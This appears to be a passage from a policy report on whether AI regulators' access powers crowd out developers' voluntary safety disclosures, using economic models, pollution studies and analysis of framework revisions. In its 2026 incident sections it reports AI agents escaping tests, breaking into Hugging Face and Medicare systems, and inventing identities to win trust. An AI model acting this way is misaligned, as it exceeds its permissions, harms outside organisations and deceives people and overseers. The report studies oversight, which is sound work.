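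Some AI faults resemble a cartel in that someone else may report them first. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may notice and tell the authorities, so the developer has good reason to report early. But if a test shows that a model deceives its developer, perhaps only a few employees know. Detection is then unlikely unless inspectors search the records or an employee speaks up, while publicity could cost the developer a great deal. By the formula for outside losses, the developer might not report even if offered a complete amnesty. Protection for whistleblowers could do more, because an employee might then report first.

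EU law already gives developers some reason to report incidents, since those that have signed the code of practice have committed to doing so. But none of the EU provisions described earlier promises a lower fine to a developer that reports its own breach. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If the developer sees a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, it will report only if it expects the fine and other losses from reporting to total less than about €60 million plus a tenth of the other losses it would suffer if caught. It can only guess at the total for reporting until the Commission has dealt with a few cases.

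## Disclosure meant to prevent regulation, and the position of rivals

Firms sometimes volunteer evidence in the hope that lawmakers will see no need to demand it. A law that demands the evidence removes this reason, so a new access power or reporting duty could reduce the voluntary disclosures that had helped delay it. One firm's disclosures may also spare its rivals from regulation, but a firm that discloses when its rivals don't may be worse off for it.

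### Disclosing just enough

*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for one investor's money. Each firm chooses how accurate its report on its prospects will be, and must publish the report whatever it shows. A regulator sees these choices and can then force both firms to report with complete accuracy, but does so only if the investor would gain more than the rule costs to make and enforce. The firms choose before they know their results, so neither is hiding bad news. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's promise, made before it runs certain tests, to publish their results.

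Suppose each of two firms succeeds with probability 0.4. An investment of 1 returns 3 if the firm succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a safe asset always returns 1. With uninformative reports, the investor picks either firm and gets 1.2 on average. With two fully accurate reports, the investor picks a successful firm if there is one (64% of the time) and the safe asset otherwise, which gives 2.28 on average. The rule is worth the difference, 1.08. If it costs more than that, the threat isn't credible, and firms that care only about the average amount they attract disclose nothing.

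If the rule costs 0.6, one firm can prevent it by publishing a report that is right 83% of the time. This raises the investor's return to 1.68, which equals the return under the rule minus its cost. The other firm can keep publishing a report no better than a coin toss. If the rule costs less than 0.36, one firm's report can't prevent it, because the regulator would still gain by imposing the rule even if that report were fully accurate.

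| Situation | Accuracy of the two reports | Investor's average return |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50% and 50% | 1.20 |
| Threat of a full-accuracy rule that costs 0.6 | 83% and 50% | 1.68 |
| Full-accuracy rule in force | 100% and 100% | 2.28, or 1.68 after its cost |
| Weak rule in force, no further threat | 55% and 55% | 1.27, before its cost |

In the second row, the investor chooses the uninformative firm 57% of the time and the informative one 43%. Under the full-accuracy rule, each firm would attract only 32% of the money on average, because some would go to the safe asset. Both firms therefore want to prevent the rule, but each would prefer the other to do it, and the rule takes effect if both wait.

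Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that such free-riding may explain why some attempts at self-regulation fail. Two cases are consistent with the model, though neither tests it. A Dutch regulator spent five years encouraging real-estate funds to agree on their own disclosure rules, provided at least 75% of them took part, but the result was unsatisfactory. Regulatory threats have sometimes worked for a while. In the early 1990s, American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities under pressure from the SEC, but still not enough, and further rules followed in 1996.

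Firms sometimes disclose more than the minimum needed to prevent regulation. When success is somewhat more likely than failure, one firm may disclose everything, because accurate reporting then makes a good report more likely. The investor can be better off under the threat of a disclosure rule than under the rule itself, since nobody has to pay for enforcement.

The paper also suggests that a regulator may need to persuade only a few large firms to disclose. This advice suits investors better than safety regulators. An investor who reads one firm's report can invest elsewhere, but a safety regulator learns little about the dangers of one developer's AI model from a detailed report on another's.

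### Once the rule is in force

In the example, firms stop volunteering information under the full-accuracy rule because they have nothing left to volunteer. The investor still knows more than before, because the firms had previously disclosed only enough to make the rule not worth its cost.

The weak rule in the last row is more worrying. If lawmakers require reports that are right 55% of the time and then treat the issue as settled, both firms do only that minimum. The investor's return drops from 1.68 to 1.27, even though both firms are now legally required to report. System cards might similarly get shorter if developers exceed the legal minimum partly to avoid stricter laws and then come to believe that no stricter law is possible.

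That belief would be hard to justify now, since New York and Illinois have already gone further than California. As long as a stricter rule is possible, a developer still has a reason to disclose more than the current rule requires. A new regulator may strengthen that reason, because adding a duty is probably easier once the officials who would enforce it are in place.

An access power can also work as a threat, because a regulator decides each time whether to use it. Suppose a developer has ten safety findings, inspectors would discover half of those it withholds, and an inspection costs the regulator as much as two findings are worth. If the developer volunteers six, inspectors can expect to discover only two of the remaining four, so the regulator has no reason to send them. If better inspectors would discover 80% of the withheld findings, the developer has to volunteer eight to avoid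 an inspection.

A regulator that always inspected would remove this incentive. If the developer then volunteered nothing, the ordinary inspectors would discover five findings, one fewer than the threat of inspection produced. The better inspectors would discover eight, the same as under the threat, but the regulator would have to pay for the inspection. Here an access power that the regulator can use but usually doesn't complements volunteered evidence. The threat works only if the regulator has some idea how many findings exist and how serious they are. Otherwise the developer could volunteer a few trivial ones and present them as the whole list.

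### Evidence from toxic emissions

Much of the evidence on voluntary action under threat of regulation is about pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models firms that cut pollution to keep consumers from campaigning for a law. In a simplified example, the law would be worth 10 to consumers, but organising and lobbying for it would cost them 4. Firms can then prevent the campaign with voluntary cuts worth 6. If campaigning costs more than 10, firms needn't do anything. If it costs very little, they have to offer almost everything the law would require, and may prefer to fight the law instead. Making campaigns cheaper therefore doesn't always lead to more voluntary action.

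The paper tests the idea with data from a public register. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much they release of several hundred toxic chemicals. Releases of 17 of these, which the paper describes as unregulated, fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where two large conservation groups had more members per head had lower releases per dollar of output, even after correcting for any effect of pollution on membership. Maxwell and colleagues use membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But people in those states may also pressure factories as customers, neighbours or employees, so the pattern doesn't show that firms were reacting to possible laws.

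Factories were required to report their releases to the register. Maxwell and colleagues think this made campaigning easier by showing residents what local factories released, and so increased the threat of further rules. If so, a reporting duty led to more voluntary action because it made a stricter law more likely. No comparable figures exist from before the register, however, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

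In 1991 the EPA asked companies to voluntarily reduce their releases of 17 chemicals. It called the programme 33/50 because it aimed to cut releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, the EPA invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996 releases fell by 59.3% among participants and 42.9% among the others.

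The difference between those figures could be misleading, because companies that already planned to cut pollution had the most reason to join. Innes and Sam studied about 320 manufacturers, corrected statistically for unobserved differences between participants and non-participants, and estimate that joining reduced participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Most of the effect came in the first year, which seems fast for companies that had only just begun to plan. But participants in the sample don't seem to have joined merely to claim credit for past cuts, because they had cut their releases by only 18.5% in the two years before the programme, compared with 35.5% for the others.

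Other researchers found smaller effects or none. *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found a significant reduction among chemical companies, but Innes and Sam put it at less than 19%. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the program. The 126 facilities that had also made their own commitments cut releases by 46.3% between 1991 and 1995, and the rest by 42.8%. After adjusting for other differences, Vidovic and Khanna found no sign that a facility's commitment had reduced its releases.

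These results may be compatible. The facilities without their own commitments still belonged to participating companies, so some may have made cuts because of the programme. Comparing them with the committed facilities would then miss part of the programme's effect. The comparison still suggests that outsiders could learn little from a facility's own pledge about how much it would cut.

Innes and Sam also found that companies were more likely to join if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Joining then reduced their rate of inspections by an estimated 26% and of enforcement actions by 44%, although EPA had said that participants would get no special treatment. A regulator's existing powers can therefore encourage voluntary action if firms expect lighter scrutiny in return, but the regulator loses the information that the missing inspections would have produced.

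All of these studies measure emissions rather than how much firms volunteer to disclose. The compulsory register also let EPA check a company's pledge against its later emissions, which a regulator couldn't easily do if companies had no duty to report.

### When nobody wants to be the only one examined

If only one developer hosts an embedded assessment, only its problems appear in the evaluators' report. Customers may conclude that it is less safe than competitors nobody has examined, and people who want to sue it have more evidence to use.

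Suppose two developers each decide whether to host. A developer that hosts gains 2 from being believed. It loses 4 from exposure if it hosts alone, or 1 if both host.

| | Rival hosts | Rival doesn't host |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Developer doesn't host | 0 | 0 |

Neither developer wants to start hosting alone, but neither wants to stop if both are hosting. It is therefore stable for both to host or for neither to, though both developers prefer that both host. A developer will host voluntarily only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to host.

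A mandate removes this doubt and makes each developer better off by 1. The assessments count as compelled, so they increase total information but not volunteered evidence. The mandate also gives developers something new to volunteer, since a developer that has been assessed might publish its evaluators' full report. It might hesitate, though, if no other developer would publish.

The developers could also agree to host, since neither would gain by breaking the agreement. But each would have to trust the other to keep it, and AI companies have revised some of their earlier voluntary commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a stronger kind of agreement. In its model, two developers race for a large prize and can go faster by ignoring safety precautions. Each may pledge to be safe, but the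 pledge binds only if the other makes it too. The other developer or an outside institution can then punish a developer that breaks a binding pledge.

In Han and colleagues' model, if ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour spreads when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though both developers would be better off taking precautions. They find that binding pledges can improve safety in that range without punishing all risk-taking. Punishing all of it would hold back useful innovation in the model when the danger is lower. But a disaster in the model wipes out only the developer's own gains. If it also harmed everyone else, far lower risks would justify precautions. The paper is about safe conduct, but developers could use the same kind of pledge to commit to hosting assessments, with a penalty for any that withdrew after its rival had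 agreed to host.

The case for a mandate in the two-developer example depends on several assumptions. The first is that the rule covers every serious rival. Suppose there are three developers, and the loss from exposure is 4 for a developer that hosts alone, 2.5 each if two host and 1 each if all three do. If the rule doesn't cover a foreign rival, the two that must host each end up with a payoff of −0.5. They might reasonably oppose the rule, or volunteer less elsewhere to limit their losses. The EU can regulate American developers that offer models there, but not a competitor that stays out of the EU market.

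The cost of exposure must also fall when rivals share it. This seems plausible for reputation, since customers who learn that every developer has problems have less reason to switch. It is less plausible for lawsuits, because a developer's damages don't shrink when somebody sues its rival too. Shared exposure could even raise the cost if it convinced the public that the whole technology was dangerous. In the example, both developers gain from a mandate only if the shared cost is below 2. At 3, each would lose 1, and the regulator would need to justify the mandate by its public benefit.

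A developer might also profit from staying out while its rival is examined. If customers who read about the rival's problems moved to the unexamined developer, and this was worth 1.5 to it, it would gain more by staying out than the 1 it gets when both host. A voluntary agreement would then fail even if both developers had trusted each other at the start. A mandate could still leave both better off, but only if the regulator enforced it.

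### When developers compete to look safest

Disclosure can also be a way to attract customers. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, if the investor would choose the safe asset without good evidence, the two firms compete to be more accurate until both disclose everything. A firm loses nothing from a bad report, because it wouldn't have received the money anyway. AI developers may face similar pressure from a hospital that won't buy a model without proof that it is safe. A legal minimum for disclosure adds little in such a market, but where buyers are less demanding, it can take away a developer's chance to stand out.

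Suppose developer A has good safety evidence and developer B has poor evidence, so B discloses only what the law requires. A's payoff rises by 3 if it discloses visibly more than B. Disclosing the first level of detail lowers its payoff by 1, the second by another 2 and the third by another 4.

| Legal minimum | A discloses | B discloses | Volunteered | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 level | 0 levels | 1 | 1 |
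| One level | 2 levels | 1 level | 1 | 3 |
| Two levels | 2 levels | 2 levels | 0 | 4 |

The lower minimum leads A to disclose a second level, because it can still get ahead of B for less than 3. Under the higher minimum, A stops volunteering information, because a third level would cost more than it earned. Total information rises in both cases because B now has to disclose.

The total amount of safety evidence disclosed can fall if customers decide that any developer that obeys the law is safe enough. Suppose developer A used to publish ten test results and developer B none. If a new law requires three from each, A may cut back to three, and the total drops from ten to six. A regulator can reduce this risk by leaving developers something useful to compete on. For example, NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not require mileage, so Waymo could still distinguish itself by publishing its own.

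System cards look more like this kind of competition, since developers already disclose more in them than the law requires. Embedded assessments seem closer to the two-developer example, because the evaluators can find problems that a developer would never choose to advertise. If a mandate to host embedded assessments covers the main rivals, it is therefore less likely to crowd out volunteered evidence than a required format for system cards.

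## What AI developers have disclosed as access powers arrived

Rules for AI developers took effect in three steps. EU duties began in August 2025, California's SB 53 followed in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since August 2026. Developers were already volunteering safety evidence before August 2025, so the evidence they made public can be compared at each stage.

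| Period | Volunteered | Reported under a duty or a request |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | System cards, some of them late or missing; safety frameworks; models for testing by the UK and US institutes | No safety reports under either law |
| August to December 2025 | System cards and government testing continue | Signatories of the EU code owe the AI Office their frameworks, reports on their models and reports of serious incidents |
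| January to July 2026 | OpenAI offers the Commission a cybersecurity model; Anthropic offers one to an EU agency; both publish first accounts of escaped agents, though lawyers dispute whether these were voluntary | SB 53 adds published frameworks, reasons for changing them and summaries of risk from internal use |
| From August 2026 | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and tells Australia about another incident | Developers answer the Commission's requests |

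Developers kept volunteering evidence after each step. That doesn't rule out crowding out, because they might have volunteered more without the new rules.

### Promises before the rules

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to let outsiders test their models, share information about risks with governments, and publish reports on what new models could do and where they fell short. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Neither set of promises carried a penalty. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), twelve developers have published a safety framework since the summit.

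In 2025 several reports on new models came late or not at all. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

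The Google and OpenAI lapses came before the EU duties began, so no rule then in force can have crowded out those reports. The lapses also make any before-and-after comparison depend on its starting point. Later disclosure may look like an improvement over the spring of 2025, but it may not look like one against the promises of 2023. xAI published its card less than three weeks after the EU duties took effect, which might have been a response to them or the end of a delay.

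Developers continued to volunteer models for government testing during this period. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with the testing bodies, and sees the pattern as an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. If that was the motive, a law could reduce this kind of volunteering, since a developer can't prevent a law that already exists. But neither country has yet given its testing institute the power to demand a model, so developers would still have that motive.

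### What the transparency scores can detect

The longest series of measurements is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including information about training data, computing power, risks and use. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023, and fourteen averaged 58 in May 2024. In the third edition, in December 2025, the average was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

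The third edition changed the test in the same year that EU duties began, so the 18-point fall that year may not be evidence of crowding out. The edition added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A developer could therefore lose points without withdrawing any disclosures.

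Even with a constant set of indicators, the index couldn't separate volunteered evidence from compelled evidence, because a disclosure earns the same credit whether or not a law required it. EU law, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The index also covers only public disclosures. If a developer reported a test result confidentially to the AI Office instead of continuing to publish it, the developer's score would fall even as the regulator learned more.

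The rise in 2024 is more informative about volunteering. The researchers asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. The researchers had no power to compel disclosure, so much of the earlier silence seems to have continued only because nobody had asked, or because developers hadn't expected a published score.

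*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses developers' promises rather than their disclosures. It scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

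All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Phrases such as "may consider" gave developers discretion over important steps, including pauses in development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

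The study can't detect crowding out, because it rates developers' promises at one point in time, not the evidence they shared. But it provides a baseline for judging whether SB 53's penalties make frameworks vaguer. Much of the wording was already vague by December 2025, so anyone who finds vague frameworks in 2027 would need to check whether they had become vaguer before attributing this to the penalties.

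No published study seems to compare developers' reports on their models before and after the EU code. Outsiders would find such a study hard to do because the reports the code requires go confidentially to the AI Office. They could compare the public system cards, but a shorter card might mean either that the developer had become more secretive or that it had moved detail into its confidential report.

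### Changes to the safety frameworks

Zhu's study comes closer to a before-and-after test. He collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, he checked whether someone reading the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, and 64% of the changes were silent by a strict standard, under which the account has to identify the change and its direction. By a lenient standard, under which it is enough to mention the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. (xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.)

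Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across the twelve revisions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where developers provided a summary of changes, they didn't mention 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. This resembles the selective disclosure in the economic models, although Zhu doesn't infer intent to conceal. People who write summaries of changes may be more interested in what they have added.

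One of these changes concerns access. OpenAI's first framework promised to continue enabling "external research and government access". OpenAI weakened that promise in the second version, in April 2025, before any of the three legal steps. That version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes does not mention this.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Under the strict standard, the silent share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from this, and the rise could be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the eight revisions produces at least as large a rise in the average silent share, from the first three to the last five, 29% of the time.

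The two periods also cover different companies, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision with an account in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share barely changed, going from 61% to 63%. The revisions also show no sign that making promises enforceable led developers to weaken them faster. Across all twelve revisions, 78% of changes before January 2026 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. However, California had adopted the law months earlier, so developers could have prepared for it.

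These figures depend on judgement. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first pass and the later checks. Their coding matched Zhu's well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it.

### Anthropic's rewrite

The largest of these revisions came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it no longer promises to do so if it has no significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would move ahead, which could make the world less safe.

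Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that applied only to itself, but its explanation did not identify 58 of the 86 changes by the strict standard, or 27 by the lenient one. Those 27 included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

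The rewrite also introduced regular risk reports, so Anthropic promised more disclosure and less restraint at the same time. Counting disclosures would make the rewrite look like an improvement.

Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document, a change the published account doesn't mention. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would think the commitments had disappeared. They were relabelled rather than crowded out, but the move makes the record harder to check. Anthropic lists the changes to the compliance document, which had gone through four versions by July 2026, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions that readers would need to check the list.

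Anthropic does volunteer more than either law requires in one respect. It has published a redline, a copy that marks every change, for five of its seven policy revisions, including the one from version 3.0 to 3.1, after SB 53 took effect. It didn't publish one for the February rewrite, where a redline would have been the most useful.

### The escaped agents of summer 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI disclosed this quickly, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and had good reason to trace it. In the model of self-reporting, a developer that is likely to be found out gains little by waiting, so this case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a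 problem that nobody else could see.

Anthropic's disclosure is a better test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Some of the activity dated back to April. Anthropic published these cases on 30 July and later added a fourth. A developer that feared compulsory disclosure could have chosen not to look, but Anthropic carried out its review at least three days before the Commission gained its powers. But Anthropic may have regarded the search as unavoidable, because after OpenAI's announcement a regulator was bound to ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

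Officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission early, and expected the companies to provide more information (Foo, 2026). The most detailed public account of the Hugging Face attack came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. OpenAI had let the two organisations examine what happened, so they could describe how about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The Commission had already begun to use its powers by then, so the powers at least didn't stop OpenAI from volunteering a detailed account.

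Governments and independent researchers also learned about unauthorised behaviour by AI agents without relying on developers' disclosures. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, such as inventing identities to win a software maintainer's trust. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes these tests among 18 incidents from 2026, and also mentions an independent laboratory that traced similar behaviour back to March.

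Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record is "selected by disclosure". OpenAI and Anthropic dominate it, perhaps only because they looked harder or published more. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission knew of incidents at other companies too (ECO).

### The Australian case

OpenAI was slower to inform a government in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the unauthorised access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks.

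If the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied in Australia from the day OpenAI learned of the access, it would have expired by 5 September at the latest. This is consistent with developers informing governments faster where they have a duty to do so or a power is about to take effect. But a company needs time to work out what its agents did, and that may have taken longer here than in July, when Hugging Face had already investigated its side of the attack.

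The two cases also differ in publicity. In the Hugging Face case, the public already knew about the attack, and OpenAI's silence would soon have looked like concealment. If the Australian government didn't know about the access, the bad news might have stayed private for some time without OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI did disclose it, so the delay isn't evidence of a refusal to volunteer. But a month's delay can matter as much as a missing report to an official who has to protect patients' records.

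### Whether American law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state laws on AI incidents arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as injury, death or very large financial damage.

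The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception, and applies only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena go through these conditions in turn:

- The agents bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI or had merely used every available means to finish the task.
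- OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exemption for tests probably doesn't apply.
- The attack caused limited damage and no injuries, which makes it hard to argue that it showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

A developer must resolve all of these questions itself before it knows whether it has to report, even though reports are meant to help officials answer them. A required report needs little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI's public account therefore contained more than the law would have required in a report. The account was probably voluntary under California law, though EU law may have required a report to the Commission.

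Arnold and Llerena also point out that as long as most reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't. This is partly why they recommend broader reporting duties, with powers to investigate afterwards.

### What the Commission asked for

OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May 2026. George Osborne, who runs the company's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states that month to explain its plans for sharing defensive cybersecurity tools, the American radio station KFGO reported. By June, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. Virkkunen pointed out at the time that providing information and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory in August.

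The offers fit the idea that developers volunteer more when regulators are about to gain powers of access. They also fit a simpler explanation, that both companies had just built models with strong hacking skills and European governments wanted help against hackers. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act against model developers and can't fine Anthropic under it.

Sources date the AI Office's first formal requests to either 24 or 29 August, but the later date can't be right for all the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The later date comes from Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and may be the date of the announcement, because 29 August was a Saturday and Boursorama's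 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One set, on safety, went to some of the companies with the most advanced models, though the Commission didn't name the companies. It asked them about security, testing by outsiders and how they monitor their models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

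The other set concerned copyright and training data. By Mondaq's account, the Commission sent these binding questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Companies that had done one or the other did not receive them. This is limited but direct evidence of how the Commission uses its power. If it does the same with safety evidence, developers will have a reason to volunteer some.

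The European Commission had demanded further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel that same day to discuss models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor, according to its page on the panel. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites but has not verified.

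If Euronews is right, the companies volunteered documents before the Commission sent a formal request. They were still cooperating when the Commission gained its powers, but had given it less than it wanted. Outsiders don't know whether the companies held back because they expected a request anyway, because their lawyers were cautious, or because they hadn't finished their own investigations.

The companies answered the first requests, and by 9 November the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic the further questions that Virkkunen described in Lisbon, because the incident reports hadn't given it an overall view. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are technically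 harder to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates the replies to 24 November, after two requests to each company. No other source seems to confirm that date. The formal proceedings being prepared at the start of December could begin that month or in January (Bloomberg).

The replies are confidential. The Commission probably knows more than it did in July, since it has received answers to questions that the earlier reports and documents left open. The effect on voluntary disclosure is much less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents and briefed officials early, and they are the two companies that now face formal proceedings. Other developers may conclude that early disclosure didn't protect those companies. They might instead conclude that it helped if the Commission takes the companies' cooperation into account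 in any fine.

### Why these events don't isolate the effect of access

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and most of the record above concerns two of them. One decision by Anthropic accounts for about 30% of the material changes that Zhu counted in the revisions since January 2026. With so few companies, a new chief executive or a cautious lawyer could change disclosure as much as any law would.

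Developers also had more incidents to disclose. Suppose a developer has four incidents in one year and volunteers three of them. The next year its models are more capable, and it has twelve incidents and volunteers six. Outsiders would see its voluntary disclosures double, but not that the share of incidents it volunteered had fallen from three-quarters to half. Actual incidents also changed what everyone else was looking for, so a developer that said nothing in August 2026 faced more suspicion than it would have a year earlier, with or without an access power.

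Commercial pressure rose over the same period. When Anthropic loosened its promises in February, it cited its competitors' behaviour rather than the prospect of inspectors, and Google attributed its late model card to the way it had released the model. Companies' stated reasons may be incomplete, but it would be odd to ignore them and attribute the changes to a power the Commission didn't yet have.

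Developers had reason to look cooperative while American states were writing new laws, so they might have disclosed more. But President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so developers could also expect some support against European demands and might have disclosed less as a result.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so developers had two years' notice of the enforcement date. If they changed their behaviour in advance, a comparison of July with September 2026 would miss it. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July came days after the Hugging Face attack and days before the powers took effect, so its timing does little to show whether either prompted it.

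### A comparison that would do better

Comparing developers on either side of a size threshold is one way to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that changed. Developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold face the same technical progress and much the same publicity, but have different duties.

A researcher could list 20 items that no rule requires of either group and count how many each developer discloses. Suppose the average among developers just above the line falls from 10 to 9 when the duty begins, while the average among those just below rises from 6 to 8. The second group's rise suggests that the first group would have reached 12 without the duty, so the estimated crowding out is 3 items. If the duty also brings in 5 compelled items of similar value, the regulator has 14 items instead of 12, even though developers volunteer fewer.

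Comparing developers just above and below the revenue threshold mainly shows the effect of a reporting duty. The same comparison at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation comes closer to showing the effect of access powers, because the safety duties that the Commission can investigate start there. Both comparisons are limited because few developers may be near either threshold, and some could train slightly smaller models to stay below the EU one. Developers below a threshold may also disclose less because their larger rivals' reports have already informed everyone, as happened among companies when only some had to publish accounts.

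The EU's transition period for older models ends in August 2027. A researcher could compare what a single developer volunteers about its older and newer models, and see whether the gap changes when the older ones lose their exemption. Studying one company holds its lawyers, managers and politics constant. Some gap is expected because developers lose interest in documenting old models anyway, so the researcher would look for an abrupt change in the gap in August 2027.

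The Commission's clearest test of whether its access powers crowd out voluntary disclosure would be to draw lots to decide the order of its examinations, as Norway's environmental regulator did with its audits. The AI Office can't examine every developer on every subject at once, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, going by the headline of Pisonero Hernández's report. After the draw, the Commission could tell each developer which subjects it will examine in the next six months. With twelve developers and five subjects, it would have 60 combinations and could announce half of them for early examination. If developers voluntarily disclosed less on the announced subjects than on the others, that would be evidence of crowding out.

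The sixty combinations of developer and subject aren't independent cases, because they come from only twelve developers and a search on one subject may expose records about another. The AI Office would also have to log what developers tell it informally, with dates, and later examine the unannounced subjects as thoroughly as the announced ones. Otherwise it would know how much evidence developers had volunteered on each subject, but not how much they had available.

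## Proposed access regimes for AI compared

Researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to get more safety evidence from AI developers. Some would let officials inspect directly, while others would send in private evaluators or rely on developers to offer access. None of the compulsory schemes below has become law, so the predictions about what developers would volunteer are inferences from the theory and from other industries, and nobody has tested them on AI.

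### Supervision on the model of banking

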